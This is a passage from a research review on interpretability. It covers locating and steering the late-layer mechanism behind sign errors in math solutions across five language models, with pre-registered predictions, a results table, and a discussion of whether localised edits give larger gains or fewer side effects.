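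The researchers gave five models determinants and integrals that require integration by parts: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Phi-4 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Language models acting as judges kept a wrong solution only if its first wrong value had the correct magnitude but the wrong sign. An annotating model marked the sign, and a script checked its position. Together with matching signs from correct solutions, these made up 3,253 cases. The researchers used 1,000 of them to choose layers and directions and held back the rest.

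They located the decision inside each model as follows:

1. Replay the model's own solution up to the token before the sign.
2. Apply the logit lens after every layer and record the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus that of the other sign.
3. Calculate how much each MLP adds directly to the lead, and select the late layers that add most.

Among errors with a clear lead, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Correct signs mostly followed the same pattern. Llama's main layers, for example, were 77 and 79 out of 80.

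To change the sign, they took the difference between the unembedding vectors for minus and plus, rescaled it to length one to get a direction d, and subtracted it from the selected layers' outputs:

h_new = h − α (h · d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h along d. The main results use α = 3, which reverses that part and doubles its size.

#### The predictions and the results

Before scoring each model's held-out cases, the researchers recorded six predictions with numerical pass marks:

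- The lead of the wrong sign peaks late.
- The selected layers push towards the sign the model wrote.
- The direction separates written minuses from written pluses.
- Removing the direction, or ablating the layers, reduces the lead.
- Correct solutions respond in a specified way.
- Steering changes wrong signs, while a random direction of the same size does not.

For Phi-4, they predicted that the interventions would fail. Of the 29 scored predictions, 23 held. Four of the six misses were for Gemma, because the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones. They added Llama's steering test on determinants later and label it exploratory.

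The table gives the share of minus signs that steering turned into plus signs, using both batches of cases:

| Model | Determinants, wrong solutions | Determinants, correct solutions | Integrals, wrong solutions | Integrals, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |
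| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

Steering with a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs in wrong solutions, so the effect is specific to this direction. But the direction controls whether the model writes a minus, regardless of whether a minus is correct. In Llama, steering turned nearly every correct minus into an error and changed none of the 118 correct plus signs. Steering was even less selective in Mistral, where it also turned 121 of 138 correct plus signs into errors.

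Qwen's integrals are an exception that the overall conclusion does not mention. Steering changed 13 of 35 minus signs in wrong solutions and none of 50 in correct ones, perhaps because the model favoured the correct ones more strongly. The test scored only the sign, so it does not yet show that steering repairs solutions. When steering was strong, full solutions often ended without a readable answer.

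The edit failed to repair errors partly because of how the researchers built the direction. Subtracting the "minus rather than plus" direction from the output should favour plus in any solution. To write the correct sign, a model must also work out which one the expression needs, for example by tracking the alternating signs in a determinant. It may do that in earlier layers, which the search for direct contributions would miss.

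The researchers also copied the late layers' average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones, but this fixed almost no errors. In Llama's layer 79, it fixed 8 of 189 errors when the donor solutions had the same written sign. This fits the idea that these layers do the same job in correct and wrong solutions, though an average over many problems would be unlikely to contain the right sign for a particular one.

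#### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4's errors were among the most sharply located, with 97% of the determinant peaks and all the integral peaks in the last quarter. Its wrong signs also led by much more, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in most other sets of errors. Fifteen MLP layers supported the written sign, and the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19% of the MLPs' total push. Replacing all fifteen layers' outputs with their averages reduced the lead by just 1.34 logits.

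Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a mechanism can be well located and still hard to change. That conclusion depends on what counts as locating it. They chose layers by how much each contributed directly to the logits, but ablations then showed that Phi-4 could do without those layers. If locating a mechanism requires a successful causal test, the study never located it in Phi-4. The results for the other models are a greater problem for anyone hoping to repair errors, because the intervention worked in those models but mostly changed right and wrong signs alike.

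### Larger gains, fewer side effects and explanations

Locating a mechanism could help an editor in three ways, and the evidence differs for each. The evidence that editing the located components produces a larger gain than editing others is weak. Edits to facts succeed at many layers, and optimised edits to random heads can match edits to selected ones. The main exception is the lookup layers studied by Guo and colleagues, where edits carried over to other questions and were harder to undo, although they did not have a higher success rate on the edited prompt.

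Some evidence suggests that editing a located mechanism has fewer side effects, but it is inconsistent. Lookup edits disturbed similar facts slightly less than other edits did. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) trained models from five families to stop asking needless questions, updating either all layers or only those where steering had worked. The localised update reliably met standards set in advance only in Qwen2.5-3B, where updating all layers suppressed too many useful questions. In three other families, the localised update failed, while updating all layers passed in six of seven runs. In Phi-4, the localised update passed in one of three runs. The researchers had written down two rules to predict which update would work better, and both failed.

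The best-supported benefit of locating a mechanism is that it helps explain the results of trying to change it. ROME's formula explains why Niu and colleagues' edit to "the authors" did not reach "the pilots", and the sign direction explains why steering that removes wrong minuses also removes correct ones. But predicting the next result is harder than explaining a past one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easy to steer, while layers which amplify whichever sign the model has chosen are hard to steer. Yet in wrong integrals, steering changed 81% of the minus signs in Llama, their clearest amplifier, and 37% in Qwen, their clearest case of a fixed push towards minus.
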